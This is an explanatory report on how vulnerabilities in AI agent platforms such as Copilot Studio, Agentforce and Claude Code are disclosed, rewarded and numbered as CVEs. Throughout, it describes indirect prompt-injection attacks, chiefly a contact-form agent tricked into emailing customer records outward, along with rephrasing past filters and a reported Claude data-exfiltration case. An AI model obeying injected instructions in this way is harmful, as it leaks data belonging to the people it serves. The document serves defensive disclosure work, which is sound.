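# Disclosing zero-day vulnerabilities in commercial AI agent platforms, and publishing them at product launch

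## Zero-days, coordinated disclosure and AI agent platforms

Vulnerability disclosure means telling a software vendor, and later the public, about a security flaw in the vendor's product. In 2025 and 2026, security companies and independent researchers disclosed a series of such flaws in commercial AI agent platforms, including Microsoft's Copilot Studio, Salesforce's Agentforce and Anthropic's Claude Code. They usually report a flaw to the vendor privately and publish it later. Some have published on the day they launched a product that they say stops this kind of attack, so the same document is both a public warning and an advertisement. Whether that timing harms anyone depends largely on what the vendor had fixed by then and whether customers still needed to install a fix.

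### Agents that read strangers' text

An AI agent uses a language model to read data and take actions through connected tools. An AI agent platform is a commercial product that includes such an agent or lets customers build one. The Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written with agencies from four other countries, lists the usual parts: the model, external tools, external data sources, memory and planning workflows. A person decides what to do with a chatbot's bad answer, but an agent can send the email, change the record or run the command itself.

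Every part of an agent platform that brings in outside text also gives outsiders a way in. For example, a company might use an agent to handle its website's contact form. The agent reads each new entry, looks up the customer's record and drafts a reply. An attacker could fill in the form with an instruction to collect other customers' records and email them to an outside address. The agent has permission to read records and send mail because its job requires both. If the model follows the instruction, the attacker can get the records out of the company without stealing a password or breaking into a server.

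This is indirect prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in content an agent reads, such as an email, a form entry or a web page. In a direct injection, the attacker types to the model as its user. The indirect attack works because the model receives the operator's instructions and the stranger's form entry as one stream of text. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, calls the language model a technology that "inherently does not distinguish" between instructions and data. It suggests thinking of the model as a confusable deputy, a program with authority that an outsider can trick it into misusing.

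*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a public contest in which 464 people made about 272,000 attack attempts against 13 models, most of them from 2025. They succeeded 8,648 times, and at least once against every model, at rates from 0.5% of attempts (Claude Opus 4.5) to 8.5% (Gemini 2.5 Pro). In most scenarios, an attack counted only if the agent did the harmful thing and its final reply gave the user no sign of it. In one scenario, the injected text had to make an email assistant mark a message about a critical deadline as read and leave it out of the summary. The contestants could see the conversation in advance and knew exactly which action they had to trigger. Real attackers seldom know that much, so the paper treats these rates as an upper bound for single-turn attacks.

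### What "zero-day" means

Strictly, a zero-day is a flaw that the vendor does not know about or has not fixed. Marketers often use the word for any flaw that was unknown when the finder (the person or company that discovers and reports it) found it.

People have long disagreed about what "zero-day" means. The CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC), a group at Carnegie Mellon University, has coordinated vulnerability reports since 1988. Its *Improving Definitions of Common Terms* gives three definitions of a zero-day vulnerability. In the first, neither the vendor nor the public knows of the flaw. In the second, the public learns of it before the vendor does. In the third, it becomes public before a fix exists, whether or not the vendor knew. CERT/CC points out that two people can agree that something is a zero-day without noticing that they define the term differently. The security company ESET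 uses a stricter definition in *What is a zero-day vulnerability?*, where a flaw qualifies only if attackers have used it and no fix or workaround exists. An older post by the analyst firm Securosis uses a broader definition that counts from the day of discovery, so any non-public flaw is a zero-day. Charles Miller, quoted in Evron's 2007 mailing-list post *defining 0day*, wanted to drop the word altogether and called it a "term of boast".

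The disagreement over the term matters in practice when an announcement comes after the fix. Suppose a finder discovers the contact-form flaw in November, the vendor fixes it in January, and the finder announces it in April as a zero-day. The term was right by most definitions in November, but by April it is right only in the loose sense. A customer who reads it in the strict sense will wrongly conclude that the vendor has no fix and that attackers can still use the flaw. To judge the danger in April, the customer needs to know when the flaw was fixed, whether anyone must install the fix, and whether there is any evidence of real attacks.

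### Coordinated disclosure, step by step

Coordinated disclosure means reporting a flaw privately to the vendor and agreeing when to publish, usually after a fix. CERT/CC's *Understanding CVD* divides the work among a finder, a vendor, a deployer (whoever has to install the fix) and sometimes a coordinator (an outside body that mediates). One organisation can hold several roles. The contact-form flaw would go through roughly the following steps.

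The finder discovers that the agent obeys text in the form and tests only enough to prove it, ideally with invented customers in a test account. The finder then reports the flaw privately to the vendor, with a summary, an impact assessment and a minimal demonstration. In *Establishing a Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Program to Work With Security Researchers* (2026), the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and four partner agencies suggest that the vendor set itself a time for answering the finder, such as two to three business days. They also want vendors to keep these reports separate from ordinary customer support, where staff may overlook them or disclose them by accident. From the report until publication, the flaw is under embargo, meaning that the finder and vendor keep it secret.

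Next, the vendor reproduces the flaw to confirm it and judges how serious it is. CISA tells vendors not to assume during this step that customers have followed the hardening advice. This is especially relevant to agents, because a vendor can nearly always argue that a careful customer would have given the agent fewer permissions. The vendor then prepares a fix, which may be new code, a changed setting or an added control. The agencies advise vendors to share the fix with the finder, who can check that it works, and to search the product for other flaws of the same class.

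Once a fix exists, the flaw should get an identifier, normally a CVE number assigned under rules that predate agents. The vendor includes that number in an advisory, a public notice that describes the flaw, the affected versions and the fix. Customers should be able to read it without logging in. Publishing the advisory ends the embargo. Finders generally publish their own, more technical account the same day or later.

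Deadlines keep the process from stalling. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in widely used software, gives vendors 90 days to fix a flaw. If they meet the deadline, users get another 30 days to install the patch. The team's *90+30 policy* shortens the 90 days to seven when attackers are already using the flaw. *Modes of Public Vulnerability Disclosure* (2026), an overview from the disclose.io project, treats 90 days as the industry's usual baseline but lists other deadlines: 45 days at CERT/CC, 120 at the Zero Day Initiative, and perhaps 30 for a cloud service whose vendor ships changes continuously. Since July 2025, in a trial that Willis (2025) announced, Project Zero has also named the vendor, product and deadline within about a week of reporting a flaw. It holds back the technical details, according to iTnews' *Google's Project Zero to make faster vulnerability announcements*.

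A longer embargo is not necessarily safer because, according to CISA, an attacker may find the same flaw independently, and each additional party who knows about it makes a leak more likely.

### Full disclosure and silence

Full disclosure means publishing all details of a vulnerability without waiting for a fix, sometimes without telling the vendor at all. According to CERT/CC's *Disclosure Choices*, its defenders argue that fully informed customers can protect themselves, buy more wisely and press the vendor to act. Full details also let other researchers confirm the finding. However, attackers can target users before a patch exists. *Modes of Public Vulnerability Disclosure* says that finders historically turned to full disclosure after vendors ignored or hid the vulnerabilities they had reported.

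The opposite choice is silence, in which a finder tells nobody, reports under a non-disclosure agreement, or leaves publication to the vendor's discretion, as most bug bounty programmes (schemes that pay for reports) still require. The hope is that attackers will not discover a flaw that nobody discusses, but this is hard to check because, as CERT/CC notes, undisclosed flaws are by definition out of public view. CISA tells vendors to avoid both blanket non-disclosure agreements and silent fixes, in which a vendor repairs a flaw and never mentions it.

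Finders can also publish only some of the details, describing a flaw well enough for customers to react but withholding the working attack. This is hard with agents because the attack may be a paragraph of plain English, and a clear description of the flaw may give readers most of what they need to write it.

### Where agents strain the sequence

Confirming a vulnerability assumes that the same input produces the same result. The Australian Cyber Security Centre warns that identical prompts can lead an agent to take different actions, because the model's output is partly random and its context and surroundings change. Suppose, for illustration, that an injection works in one run out of 20 and that runs are independent. A vendor's analyst who tries it ten times has a 60% chance (0.95 to the tenth power) of never seeing it work, and may close the report as not reproducible. The analyst would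 need 59 runs for a 95% chance of seeing it work at least once. The same calculation applies to testing the fix. The low success rate barely hinders an attacker who can submit the form all day.

A conventional patch corrects a particular mistake in code, but a vendor may call a vulnerability in an AI agent "fixed" when it has only taught its filter to catch the finder's sentence. Other wordings remain untested, and an attacker may get through by rephrasing. In a contest run by Dziemian and colleagues, successes kept rising in step with attempts, with no sign that contestants were running out of attacks that worked. Some strategies carried over to 21 of the 41 scenarios and to several model families. A vendor can instead remove the capability that an attack depends on. If the agent can no longer email outside addresses, for example, that route stays closed however the attacker phrases the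 request.

It may also be unclear whether the flaw is the responsibility of the company that trained the model, the company that sells the platform, a third firm that wrote the email connector, or the customer who chose the permissions. CERT/CC met an early form of this problem with a weakness common to all machine-learning classifiers trained by one standard method. *The CERT Guide to Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* (CERT/CC, 2017), in its current web edition, says that it is not easy to decide whom to notify in such a case. Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *FLARE-AI*, surveyed 12 systems for reporting AI flaws and consulted 49 experts. They found little evidence that AI developers pass reports on to competitors, even where the competitors' models could plausibly share the flaw. The finder therefore has to report to each company separately to avoid leaving some of them exposed,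 and the forms differ in what they require and have from 7 to 20 fields.

Advisories use version numbers to identify which releases are vulnerable and which are safe. The vendor of a hosted agent can change the model, its standing instructions or a filter at any time, often with no version number that customers can see. If the finder's attack fails a month later, the vendor may have fixed the flaw or swapped the model for unrelated reasons, or that attempt may have failed by chance. Developers told Longpre and colleagues that they need to know the model, its version and the channel through which the finder reached it, but most reporting forms have a dedicated field only for the model's name.

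### Who has to install the fix

A server-side fix is one the vendor applies to its own hosted service, so customers install nothing. Copilot Studio and Agentforce are hosted services, but Claude Code runs on the developer's machine and calls a model on Anthropic's servers. A flaw in Claude Code may therefore need a server-side fix, an update on every machine, or both.

When customers must update software themselves, publishing the details of a flaw leaves anyone who hasn't installed the patch open to attack, which is why Project Zero adds its 30 days. CERT/CC's *Deployment* says organisations take weeks or months to test a patch before installing it, and some never install it. Keeping the flaw secret doesn't solve the problem, since people who have never heard of it have little reason to update quickly. CERT/CC considers it impractical to warn every affected user privately, so it regards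 public disclosure as usually the best course. Automatic updates shorten the delay, though not every customer can or will use them.

A server-side fix leaves much less of a race. If the vendor has repaired its whole service by the day of publication, the attack as described no longer works on any customer. Most of the remaining risk comes from variants, such as a new wording that gets past the fix or the same trick used against a rival's platform. Customers have nothing to install, but the company with the contact form would still like to know whether someone emailed its records away before January. It has no reason to search its logs unless the vendor or the finder tells it about the flaw. Vendors feel less pressure to tell customers, because the repair can be made without their help. CERT/CC observes that flaws a vendor can fix in place, including those in cloud services, less commonly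 become public.

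## How AI companies receive reports of flaws in their agents

A finder who makes the contact-form agent email out customer records has to work out who takes such reports and whether they will treat it as a security flaw. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Salesforce all invite reports from outsiders, but they disagree about which kinds of agent misbehaviour count. Each company's decision affects how much the finder is paid and what the finder can publish.

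### Which prompt injections count

A jailbreak, in which users persuade a model to break its rules, mostly gives them text that the model should have refused to write. With an indirect injection, an attacker can take something from another person. Most of the five companies pay for reports of this second kind of harm and send jailbreak reports elsewhere, but they draw the line between the two differently.

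OpenAI has the most exact test for accepting reports. In March, OpenAI (2026) opened a Safety Bug Bounty alongside its older security bounty. The new program accepts reports of attacks in which a third party's text hijacks a victim's agent and makes it leak data or do something harmful, provided the attack works at least half the time. This threshold spares OpenAI's analysts reports they can't reproduce, but it also excludes attacks that work, say, one time in 20, which a criminal could still use by trying repeatedly.

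Microsoft rates a prompt injection Critical if it lets an attacker steal another user's data, or act with that user's privileges, without the victim doing anything. If the victim has to click something, the rating drops to Important. Microsoft doesn't count extracting the system prompt, the standing instructions that a vendor gives its model, as a vulnerability. It also doesn't normally pay for injections that affect only the person who typed them. It tells people who report Copilot flaws to take those in OpenAI's models to OpenAI, but an outsider may have no way of knowing whether the model or the product around it failed.

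Google launched an AI bounty in October 2025. According to Longpre and colleagues, Google defines four categories of prompt attack and accepts three of them, while attacks that only produce forbidden content go to other channels. Tricking the model earns no reward unless it leads to a harmful action. This explains most of an apparent contradiction between press accounts. According to SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program*, prompt injections are out of scope, but the qualifying examples in OODA Loop's *Google’s AI bounty program pays bug hunters up to $30K* include an indirect injection that makes Google Home unlock a door and another that sends a summary of someone's email to the attacker.

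Anthropic doesn't name prompt injection in its bounty terms of 7 May 2026. The programme covers "infrastructure and code" and excludes jailbreaks, hallucinations and other problems with what the model writes. An injection that makes Claude Code run an attacker's command could be covered or excluded, because it starts with a model's response and ends with a breach of a computer. On the same day, Anthropic (2026) closed an older, unpaid disclosure programme and directed people reporting flaws to the bounty. The old programme had excluded all adversarial testing of models. The bounty terms don't contain that exclusion, which may give people who report injections a slightly better chance of having their reports accepted.

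Salesforce's disclosure policy has no rule on prompt injection, so someone who finds an injection in Agentforce will learn how Salesforce classifies it only by reporting it. Salesforce asks finders to test in trial or developer editions, with test accounts, and to send full details privately.

### Where reports go and what they earn

OpenAI takes safety reports through Bugcrowd, a company that runs bounties for vendors, and may move a report between its safety and security programmes, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Expands Bug Bounty to Cover AI Abuse and 'Safety' Concerns*. Anthropic uses a similar company, HackerOne. OpenAI's safety programme pays at most $7,500, for a severe, consistently reproducible flaw reported with a clear remedy, according to Briefly's *OpenAI Launches Bug Bounty Program for Abuse and Safety Risks*.

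At a live hacking event from 17 February to 18 March 2026, Microsoft offered less for prompt injection than for code injection, an older kind of flaw. Participants could earn up to $30,000 for code injection in Microsoft 365 Copilot. Microsoft's severity table classes prompt injection as "inference manipulation", which earned at most $8,000, even at Critical severity. The event's product list did not include Copilot Studio.

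| Company | Where reports go | Rewards | When the finder may publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Bugcrowd | Up to $7,500 in the safety programme | In cooperation with OpenAI |
| Anthropic | HackerOne | $100, at its discretion, if only the documentation changes | After Anthropic's written confirmation |
| Google | AI Vulnerability Reward Program | Up to $20,000 (SecurityWeek) or $30,000 (OODA Loop) | Google allows publication, according to Longpre and colleagues |
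| Microsoft | Microsoft's researcher portal | $1,250 to $8,000 for prompt injection at the 2026 event | Under Microsoft's coordinated disclosure terms |
| Salesforce | Web form | A separate bounty programme pays; the disclosure policy offers thanks | Once Salesforce has resolved the flaw |

These AI bounty programmes are small parts of larger ones. Google had paid a little over $430,000 for flaws in its AI products by October 2025, SecurityWeek reported. It paid more than $17 million across all its programmes that year, according to its *VRP 2025 Year in Review*. Salesforce had spent more than $23 million on its bounty programme by the time it published its 2024 results.

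Finders can also sell a flaw to someone other than the vendor. 0DIN, a bounty programme run by Mozilla, pays $5,000 to $15,000 for attacks that execute commands through other companies' AI applications, including Microsoft's Copilot, the coding tool Cursor and OpenAI's Atlas browser. Its top payment is twice the maximum in OpenAI's own safety programme.

### How a report gets closed

Analysts have many reports to sort. On 1 October 2026, Google suspended its bounty for open-source software until 2027 because of a surge in automated submissions, most of them invalid (Poireault, 2026, *Google Suspends Open-Source Bug Bounty Due to AI Vulnerability Reports*). Google's AI bounty remains open. Anthropic requires a working demonstration and closes theoretical reports written by AI. At Salesforce, the company's own Agentforce agent recommends how to handle outside reports, and engineers make the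 final decision. According to daily.dev's summary of a Salesforce post, reports rose 30% in a year and the agent's accuracy is over 90%. Because the agent reads text from strangers, a vulnerability report could itself contain a prompt injection.

A company that calls a flaw "out of scope" may only mean that it won't pay a reward for it. Microsoft says a submission outside one bounty may still earn money under another, and a real flaw can fall outside all of them. The finder still has to ask about publication. Anthropic asks finders not to reveal anything about a vulnerability until it gives written permission, and it states no exception for flaws it declines to pay for. Salesforce asks finders not to disclose any "unresolved" vulnerability. If Salesforce decides never to fix a flaw, the finder could argue that the matter is resolved, but Salesforce could disagree. A careful finder would ask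 for a written answer before publishing.

A vendor that calls a flaw "model behaviour" means that the model responded badly but nobody broke the product's security. TechRadar's *Claude can be tricked into sending your private company data to hackers* describes a case where this distinction did not hold. A researcher known as Wunderwuzzi used prompt injection to make Claude collect a user's private data and upload it to the researcher's Anthropic account, at up to 30 MB per file. Anthropic first classified the report as a model safety issue but later acknowledged that data theft of this kind was in scope.

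Read literally, that label loosens the embargo, because Anthropic asks finders to keep quiet about vulnerabilities and has just told this finder that the flaw isn't one. But no one would be working on a fix when the finder published, and Anthropic might change its mind a week later. The finder could instead report the flaw to Anthropic's separate model safety bounty, but Anthropic requires participants there to sign a non-disclosure agreement, which would leave the finder much less free to publish.

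"Customer configuration" means the vendor blames the way the customer set up the agent. If the company with the contact form built its agent itself, Microsoft's 2026 event terms would exclude the flaw because it is in "a user-created agent that has an insecure design". Microsoft also excluded flaws that it could address by changing only the documentation. In Claude Code's auto-accept mode, the agent can change any file in the working folder without asking. If other software on the machine then runs one of those files, Anthropic likewise holds the user responsible. Anthropic also tells users in Claude Code's documentation to check proposed code and commands before approving them.

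This argument has some merit, because no vendor can make every combination of permissions safe. It is weaker if customers get the dangerous combination by accepting the defaults, which is consistent with CISA's advice not to assume that customers have followed hardening guidance. A useful test is whether an ordinary customer who followed the setup instructions would have the vulnerable agent. If so, the vendor can protect all such customers by changing a default.

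This label means the vendor plans no fix, so there is none for an embargo to wait for. Only customers can remove the danger, and most of them won't know about it until somebody publishes. The finder can tell them which setting is risky and how to change it, while leaving out the wording of the attack.

Finders can also go unpaid because the vendor already knows about the flaw. Anthropic expects to close many reports about bypassing Claude Code's permission prompts as duplicates while it works on a broader fix. Microsoft excludes vulnerability patterns for which it is "actively investigating broad mitigations". In both cases the flaw is real and the vendor may need months to fix it, so the finder also has a weak case for publishing early. Even when vendors pay for a report, they may not publicize the flaw. The Next Web's *Anthropic, Google, and Microsoft paid AI agent bug bounties* covers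 flaws in agents on GitHub for which the vendors paid but published no advisories.

### When the deadline runs out

None of the terms above gives the finder a fixed date for publication. Anthropic promises to acknowledge a report within three business days and then investigate promptly, while Salesforce promises an estimate. When OpenAI opened its first bounty in 2023, it required secrecy until its security team authorised release, and it aimed to give permission within 90 days (SiliconANGLE, 2023). Such an aim leaves the vendor in control of the date, which it would lose if the finder set a deadline.

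Under Google Project Zero's 90+30 policy, a vendor told of a flaw on 1 March has until 30 May to fix it. If the vendor fixes it on 20 May, Project Zero publishes the technical details on 19 June, 30 days after the fix. If the vendor has not fixed it by 30 May, Project Zero publishes the details at once, though it can allow 14 extra days for a fix that is nearly ready. The deadline puts pressure on the vendor because the vendor knows these terms from the first day.

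The extra 30 days are for installing updates, so they matter less for a hosted agent. If the vendor misses the deadline and the flaw is published, customers can't patch Copilot Studio themselves, but they can switch off a connector or remove the agent's permission to send mail. Publishing without a fix is easiest to defend when customers can take such a step and the publication tells them what it is.

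A finder who accepts a vendor's bounty terms may not be free to publish when a deadline passes. If the terms require written permission, a finder who publishes on day 90 without it could lose the reward and any legal protection that depends on following the policy. This matters more to independent researchers who need the money than to Google. A security company with a product to sell can more easily give up a bounty of a few thousand dollars to keep control of the publication date.

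OpenAI and Anthropic also have separate rules for reporting flaws they find in others' software. OpenAI's *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* (2025) covers flaws that its staff and its AI tools find. Anthropic says it aims to have people review its reports and to send them no faster than the maintainers can handle.

### Legal protection for finders

Testing someone else's computer system can be a crime. The main US law is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which prohibits unauthorised access. Since 2022, the Justice Department has told federal prosecutors not to bring charges under it for good-faith security research. According to *Policy Pulse* (2026), a newsletter from the disclose.io project, that instruction was still in effect in February 2026, but a later administration can withdraw it. It also doesn't cover civil lawsuits or state laws.

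Vendors partly fill the gap with a safe harbour, a promise not to take legal action against finders who follow the rules. Anthropic and Salesforce both offer one. Anthropic reserves the right to decide, in its "sole determination", whether a finder acted in good faith, so its promise protects finders least in a dispute.

Agents make these promises harder to rely on. An agent under test may do more than the finder intended and open a stranger's records. Anthropic allows for inadvertent access if the finder reports it and keeps nothing. Salesforce's list of forbidden conduct includes accessing other people's data and has no exception for accidents, which is a good reason to test with invented customers. An agent may also use several companies' services in one task, and a vendor can't waive the other companies' rights. OpenAI tells finders who test connections through the Model Context Protocol,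 a standard for linking agents to outside tools, to obey the third parties' terms as well.

It is also unclear how far safe harbour for security research extends to research on models. Anthropic's *Responsible Disclosure Policy* (2025) excluded adversarial testing of models from the vulnerabilities it covered, but promised legal protection only for research that followed the policy. Someone who tested a prompt injection in good faith could therefore have been left without that protection. Anthropic invited reports of jailbreaks by email but didn't expressly extend the protection to them. In a 2024 version of its bounty terms, OpenAI paid nothing for model issues but promised safe harbour to people who researched them within its rules. Other vendors could easily copy that clause.

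### What the EU Cyber Resilience Act requires

Under Article 14 of the European Union's Cyber Resilience Act, Regulation 2024/2847, manufacturers of "products with digital elements" have been required since 11 September 2026 to report any vulnerability in their products that attackers are actively exploiting. They must send an early warning within 24 hours of learning of the exploitation, a fuller notification within 72 hours, and a final report within 14 days after a fix or other remedy becomes available. For severe security incidents, the first two deadlines are the same, and the final report is due one month after the 72-hour notification.

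The reports go to a national incident response team and to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. The manufacturer must also tell affected users about the flaw and, where necessary, how to protect themselves, but the reports themselves are not public advisories. A finder's demonstration doesn't trigger the reporting deadline by itself, because the Act requires reliable evidence that a malicious actor has exploited the flaw. A vendor that receives the contact-form report in November and sees no sign of real attacks doesn't have to report the flaw under Article 14.

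Whether the duty applies to a hosted agent depends on how the vendor provides it. The Act covers software that a manufacturer supplies to customers, along with any remote processing that the manufacturer designed and the software needs for one of its functions. It appears to cover Claude Code, including the Anthropic servers it calls. It generally doesn't cover a service that customers use only through a browser, as they can with Copilot Studio and Agentforce. Cloud providers instead fall under the NIS2 Directive, a separate EU law that requires reports of significant incidents but has no equivalent rule for exploited vulnerabilities. The Act's coverage is less clear when a hosted agent also has a mobile app, because the app is a product and may not work without the hosted service. The Act therefore helps least with server-side fixes, which are already the easiest for vendors to make quietly.

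### One form for several vendors

Longpre and colleagues propose FLARE-AI, an open-source system that produces one report and can send it to several recipients, so that finders don't have to fill in a separate form for each affected company. Finders start by answering whether the flaw has already caused harm and whether someone could exploit it maliciously, and then see only the questions that apply. A third opening question diverts reports involving child sexual abuse material, which can be illegal to possess even as evidence. Finders must fill in six fields and can fill in up to 30.

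FLARE-AI accepts any flaw, including model behaviour that security bounties exclude. The finder can download the report without leaving a copy on the server, or choose recipients from dozens of developers, agencies and databases. The report is machine-readable, so a vendor's system can sort it without anyone retyping it. Several organisations have committed to accepting reports this way.

There is fairly good evidence that finders need something like this. Of the 12 reporting systems surveyed, nine allow public disclosure, eight coordinate with other organisations and only three allow anonymous reports. Many of the AI researchers consulted didn't know that OpenAI's and Anthropic's channels existed. Recipients said they urgently need to know whether a finder has published or is about to, yet only CERT/CC and Google ask this on their forms. Neither Microsoft nor Salesforce was surveyed or consulted,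 so the findings provide little direct evidence about Microsoft's Copilot Studio or Salesforce's Agentforce.

There is much less evidence that FLARE-AI works. Security researchers used early prototypes to file real flaws they had previously found, and the developers then clarified confusing terms and added missing options. Nobody has yet measured whether the system brings in more reports or speeds up fixes. It could also make embargoes harder to keep, since a report sent to six vendors at once gives six security teams the details of an unfixed attack, and the slowest may still be working on a fix when the fastest is ready to publish.

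## How a flaw in an AI agent gets a CVE number

A vendor can accept a finder's report, pay for it and fix the flaw without giving the flaw a CVE number. The number identifies a flaw but doesn't measure its severity, and a flaw can have one before a fix exists. But security teams use CVE numbers to match an advisory to a scanner result or a news story, so they can easily miss a flaw that doesn't have one.

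### Who assigns the number

MITRE, a US non-profit, runs the CVE Program with money from CISA. It leaves most of the numbering to CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs). There were 502 CNAs at the end of March 2026, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Companies to Play Bigger Role in CVE Program, Says CISA* (2026). Many are vendors that assign CVE numbers to flaws in their own products. OpenAI is a CNA, and Anthropic became one on 28 July 2026, as Callahan reported in *Anthropic's CNA Designation Marks the Industrialization of Vulnerability Discovery* (2026).

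Under the CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026), whose current version took effect on 25 August, the CNA whose scope best fits the flaw gets to decide first, which is called the right of first refusal. This CNA is usually the supplier, so the finder of the contact-form flaw has to ask the platform's vendor first, if the vendor is a CNA.

If the flaw is already public, the vendor has 72 hours to answer a request for a CVE number. If it declines or doesn't answer, the decision passes to a Root, an organisation that supervises a group of CNAs. The Root must judge for itself whether the flaw is a vulnerability. If it is, the Root has at most 72 hours from learning of the refusal to get a number assigned, either by another CNA with suitable scope or by a CNA of last resort, such as MITRE.

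No such deadline applies while the flaw is secret. If the vendor says there is no vulnerability, the finder has to open a dispute. If the vendor agrees there is a vulnerability but won't assign a number, a finder that is a CNA with suitable scope can assign one or ask a CNA of last resort to do so. A finder who disagrees with a vendor can therefore get a quicker decision by publishing. This incentive is awkward because the system has to work alongside embargoes, although the CVE Program doesn't require any particular disclosure policy.

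In August, the CVE Program also required CNAs to offer a way to request a number without accepting terms that restrict the assignment or publication of CVE records. A CNA that offers no such route loses its right of first refusal. This should help finders who face bounty terms like Anthropic's, which require written permission before publication. A vendor can keep those terms for its bounty, but it needs another route for finders who only want a number.

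A CNA can reserve a number during the embargo, but it must cancel the number if nobody ever discloses the flaw. Once the CNA makes the number public, it has 72 hours to publish the CVE record. The record names an affected product, gives the type or cause of the flaw, and links to at least one public source. The CNA should publish the record even if no fix exists.

### What counts as a vulnerability

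The CVE Program defines a vulnerability as one or more weaknesses in a product that someone can exploit to harm confidentiality, integrity or availability. The definition also covers conditions that allow "the violation of an explicit or implicit security policy". Including implicit policies helps finders, because few vendors have a written policy against failures such as a contact form emailing out the customer database.

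Behaviour that doesn't affect security should not count as a vulnerability. The attacker has to gain something, such as access to data, or take something away, such as a working service. Most of the tests are recommendations that leave room for judgement, so two CNAs can reach different conclusions about the same report without breaking a rule. A CNA that can't decide after an honest effort should assign the number.

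Settings matter a great deal for agents because much depends on what the customer allowed the agent to do. Under the CVE rules, an insecure default should count as a vulnerability, particularly if it allows direct exploitation or if its effect would surprise users. A change that an authorised user made to the default should not count if its effects are well documented or commonly understood. The rules therefore support a vendor who blames "customer configuration" more strongly when the customer changed a default.

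CNAs should also not count merely getting past an "inherently imperfect" defence as a vulnerability, unless the defence is fundamentally ineffective or has a specific implementation flaw. The CVE Program clarified this test in August, and it could exclude many reports of prompt injection. Suppose the vendor of the contact-form agent uses a filter to catch injected instructions. A finder who reports only that a new wording gets past the filter will probably fail the test. A finder who reports that the agent will email customer records to any address on a stranger's instruction has a better case, even if both ran the same experiment, because that missing restriction is a weakness however good the filter is.

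Weaknesses that the vendor can fix independently should each get their own CVE number, but two weaknesses share a number if one exists only because of the other. If a vendor's fix turns out to be incomplete, the CNA may either assign a new number or reuse the old one.

### Flaws in hosted services

For years, the CVE Program mainly numbered flaws in software that customers install. Its older *CVE Counting Rules* had CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs) check whether a flaw was in installable or customer-controlled software or only in an online service. Since version 4.0 of the rules took effect in 2024, CNAs must not decide whether to assign a number based solely on the type of technology, such as whether the product is a cloud service or uses AI. Three CVE working group chairs discuss the change in *Expected Impact of the CNA Rules 4.0*, an episode of the podcast We Speak CVE.

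If every product in a CVE record exists only as a hosted service, the CNA must add the tag "exclusively-hosted-service". The tag lets customers know they have nothing to install. It doesn't apply when a flaw affects both a hosted and an installed product. The CVE Program's *CVE CNA Workshop Meeting Notes 2024* (2024) give the example of a flaw that affects only the hosted version of Word. Its record gets the tag even though customers can also install Word.

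These rules still leave vendors considerable freedom. A CNA should disclose and number a flaw that could cause significant harm, or that requires other people to act or assess their risk. In its CVE assignment policy, OpenAI (2025) says it will generally number flaws in software it distributes but generally won't reserve numbers for server-side issues. OpenAI could defend this on the grounds that users don't have to do anything after a server-side fix, rather than because the product is in the cloud. That defence is weaker when an attacker could have stolen data before the fix, because customers then have a risk to assess even with no patch to install.

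A flaw in OpenAI's Atlas browser involved both installed software and a website. According to *CVE-2026-11326 Detail*, an entry in the US government's National Vulnerability Database, older versions of Atlas gave any page on OpenAI's domain access to privileged browser functions. An attacker could exploit a separate flaw in OpenAI's forum to reach those functions and read the user's browsing history. The CVE record covers Atlas and names a version to upgrade to. OpenAI could repair the forum flaw on its website without users installing anything.

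Flaws in hosted agents sometimes get CVE numbers. CVELogic's *openai CVE Vulnerabilities & CVE List* includes CVE-2025-7021, a flaw in OpenAI's hosted Operator agent that let a malicious site imitate browser controls and capture what the user typed. The record appeared in July 2025, four months before OpenAI published its policy. Microsoft has also numbered flaws in hosted agents, including CVE-2026-21520 in Copilot Studio and EchoLeak in Microsoft 365 Copilot.

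### Three reports, three answers

Suppose a finder discovers that a coding agent installed on developers' computers will run a command hidden in a project's files without asking the developer. This flaw should get a CVE number because the attacker gains control of someone else's machine, the record can name the affected versions, and every user has to update. It should not get one if the agent ran the command without asking only because the developer had turned off confirmations, knowing what that meant.

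*The Vulnerability With No CVE* (Salomon, Shaked and Noga, 2026) cites a similar real case, CVE-2025-55284 in Claude Code, where a too-permissive default list of allowed commands let an attacker read files and send their contents over the network. Anthropic fixed it in version 1.0.4. Anthropic was not yet a CNA in August 2025, so another CNA must have assigned the number. The code editor Zed also got a CVE number that month for a similar flaw, in its agent's permission checks.

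It is harder to predict whether data theft through a hosted assistant, such as the contact-form agent, will get a CVE number. The flaw fits the definition because it lets a stranger obtain customer records that the company meant to keep private. If the finder plans to publish, the vendor should assign a number and add the hosted-service tag. A hosted assistant may have no version number, but the CNA can use dates in the record instead. A vendor with a policy like OpenAI's would probably still decline. The finder's best option would be to publish after the fix and then take the request to a Root, which would have to make its own decision.

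Finally, a user's prompt should not get a CVE number if all it does is make a model write an abusive poem or explain something it should have refused to explain. The user has gained no access, and nobody else has lost anything. If breaking the vendor's content rules counted as violating a security policy, as a finder might argue, almost every bad answer would be a vulnerability. OpenAI's CVE policy excludes jailbreaks and hallucinations by name. SecurityWeek reported that OpenAI's safety bounty is open to problems that don't meet the criteria for a security vulnerability, so the finder can still be paid for some of them.

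### Classifying and scoring the contact-form flaw

A CVE record must give the type or cause of the flaw, normally with an entry from the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a public catalogue of the kinds of mistake that many products can contain. A CVE number, by contrast, identifies one flaw in one product, or in several products that share the same code. For the contact-form flaw, a CNA might choose CWE-1427, which covers failure to neutralise input that ends up in a language model's prompt, or CWE-862, missing authorisation, because the agent sent records to an outside address without any check that it was allowed to. A record may list both, which would direct readers towards restricting what the agent can do as well as handling the text better.

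CVSS measures the severity of a flaw. In version 3.1, which many records still use, the base score comes from eight choices, four of which concern how easy the attack is. An attacker reaches the contact form over the internet (a weight of 0.85) and needs no special conditions (0.77), no account (0.85) and no action from an employee (0.85). Multiplying these four weights together and then by a constant of 8.22 gives 3.887.

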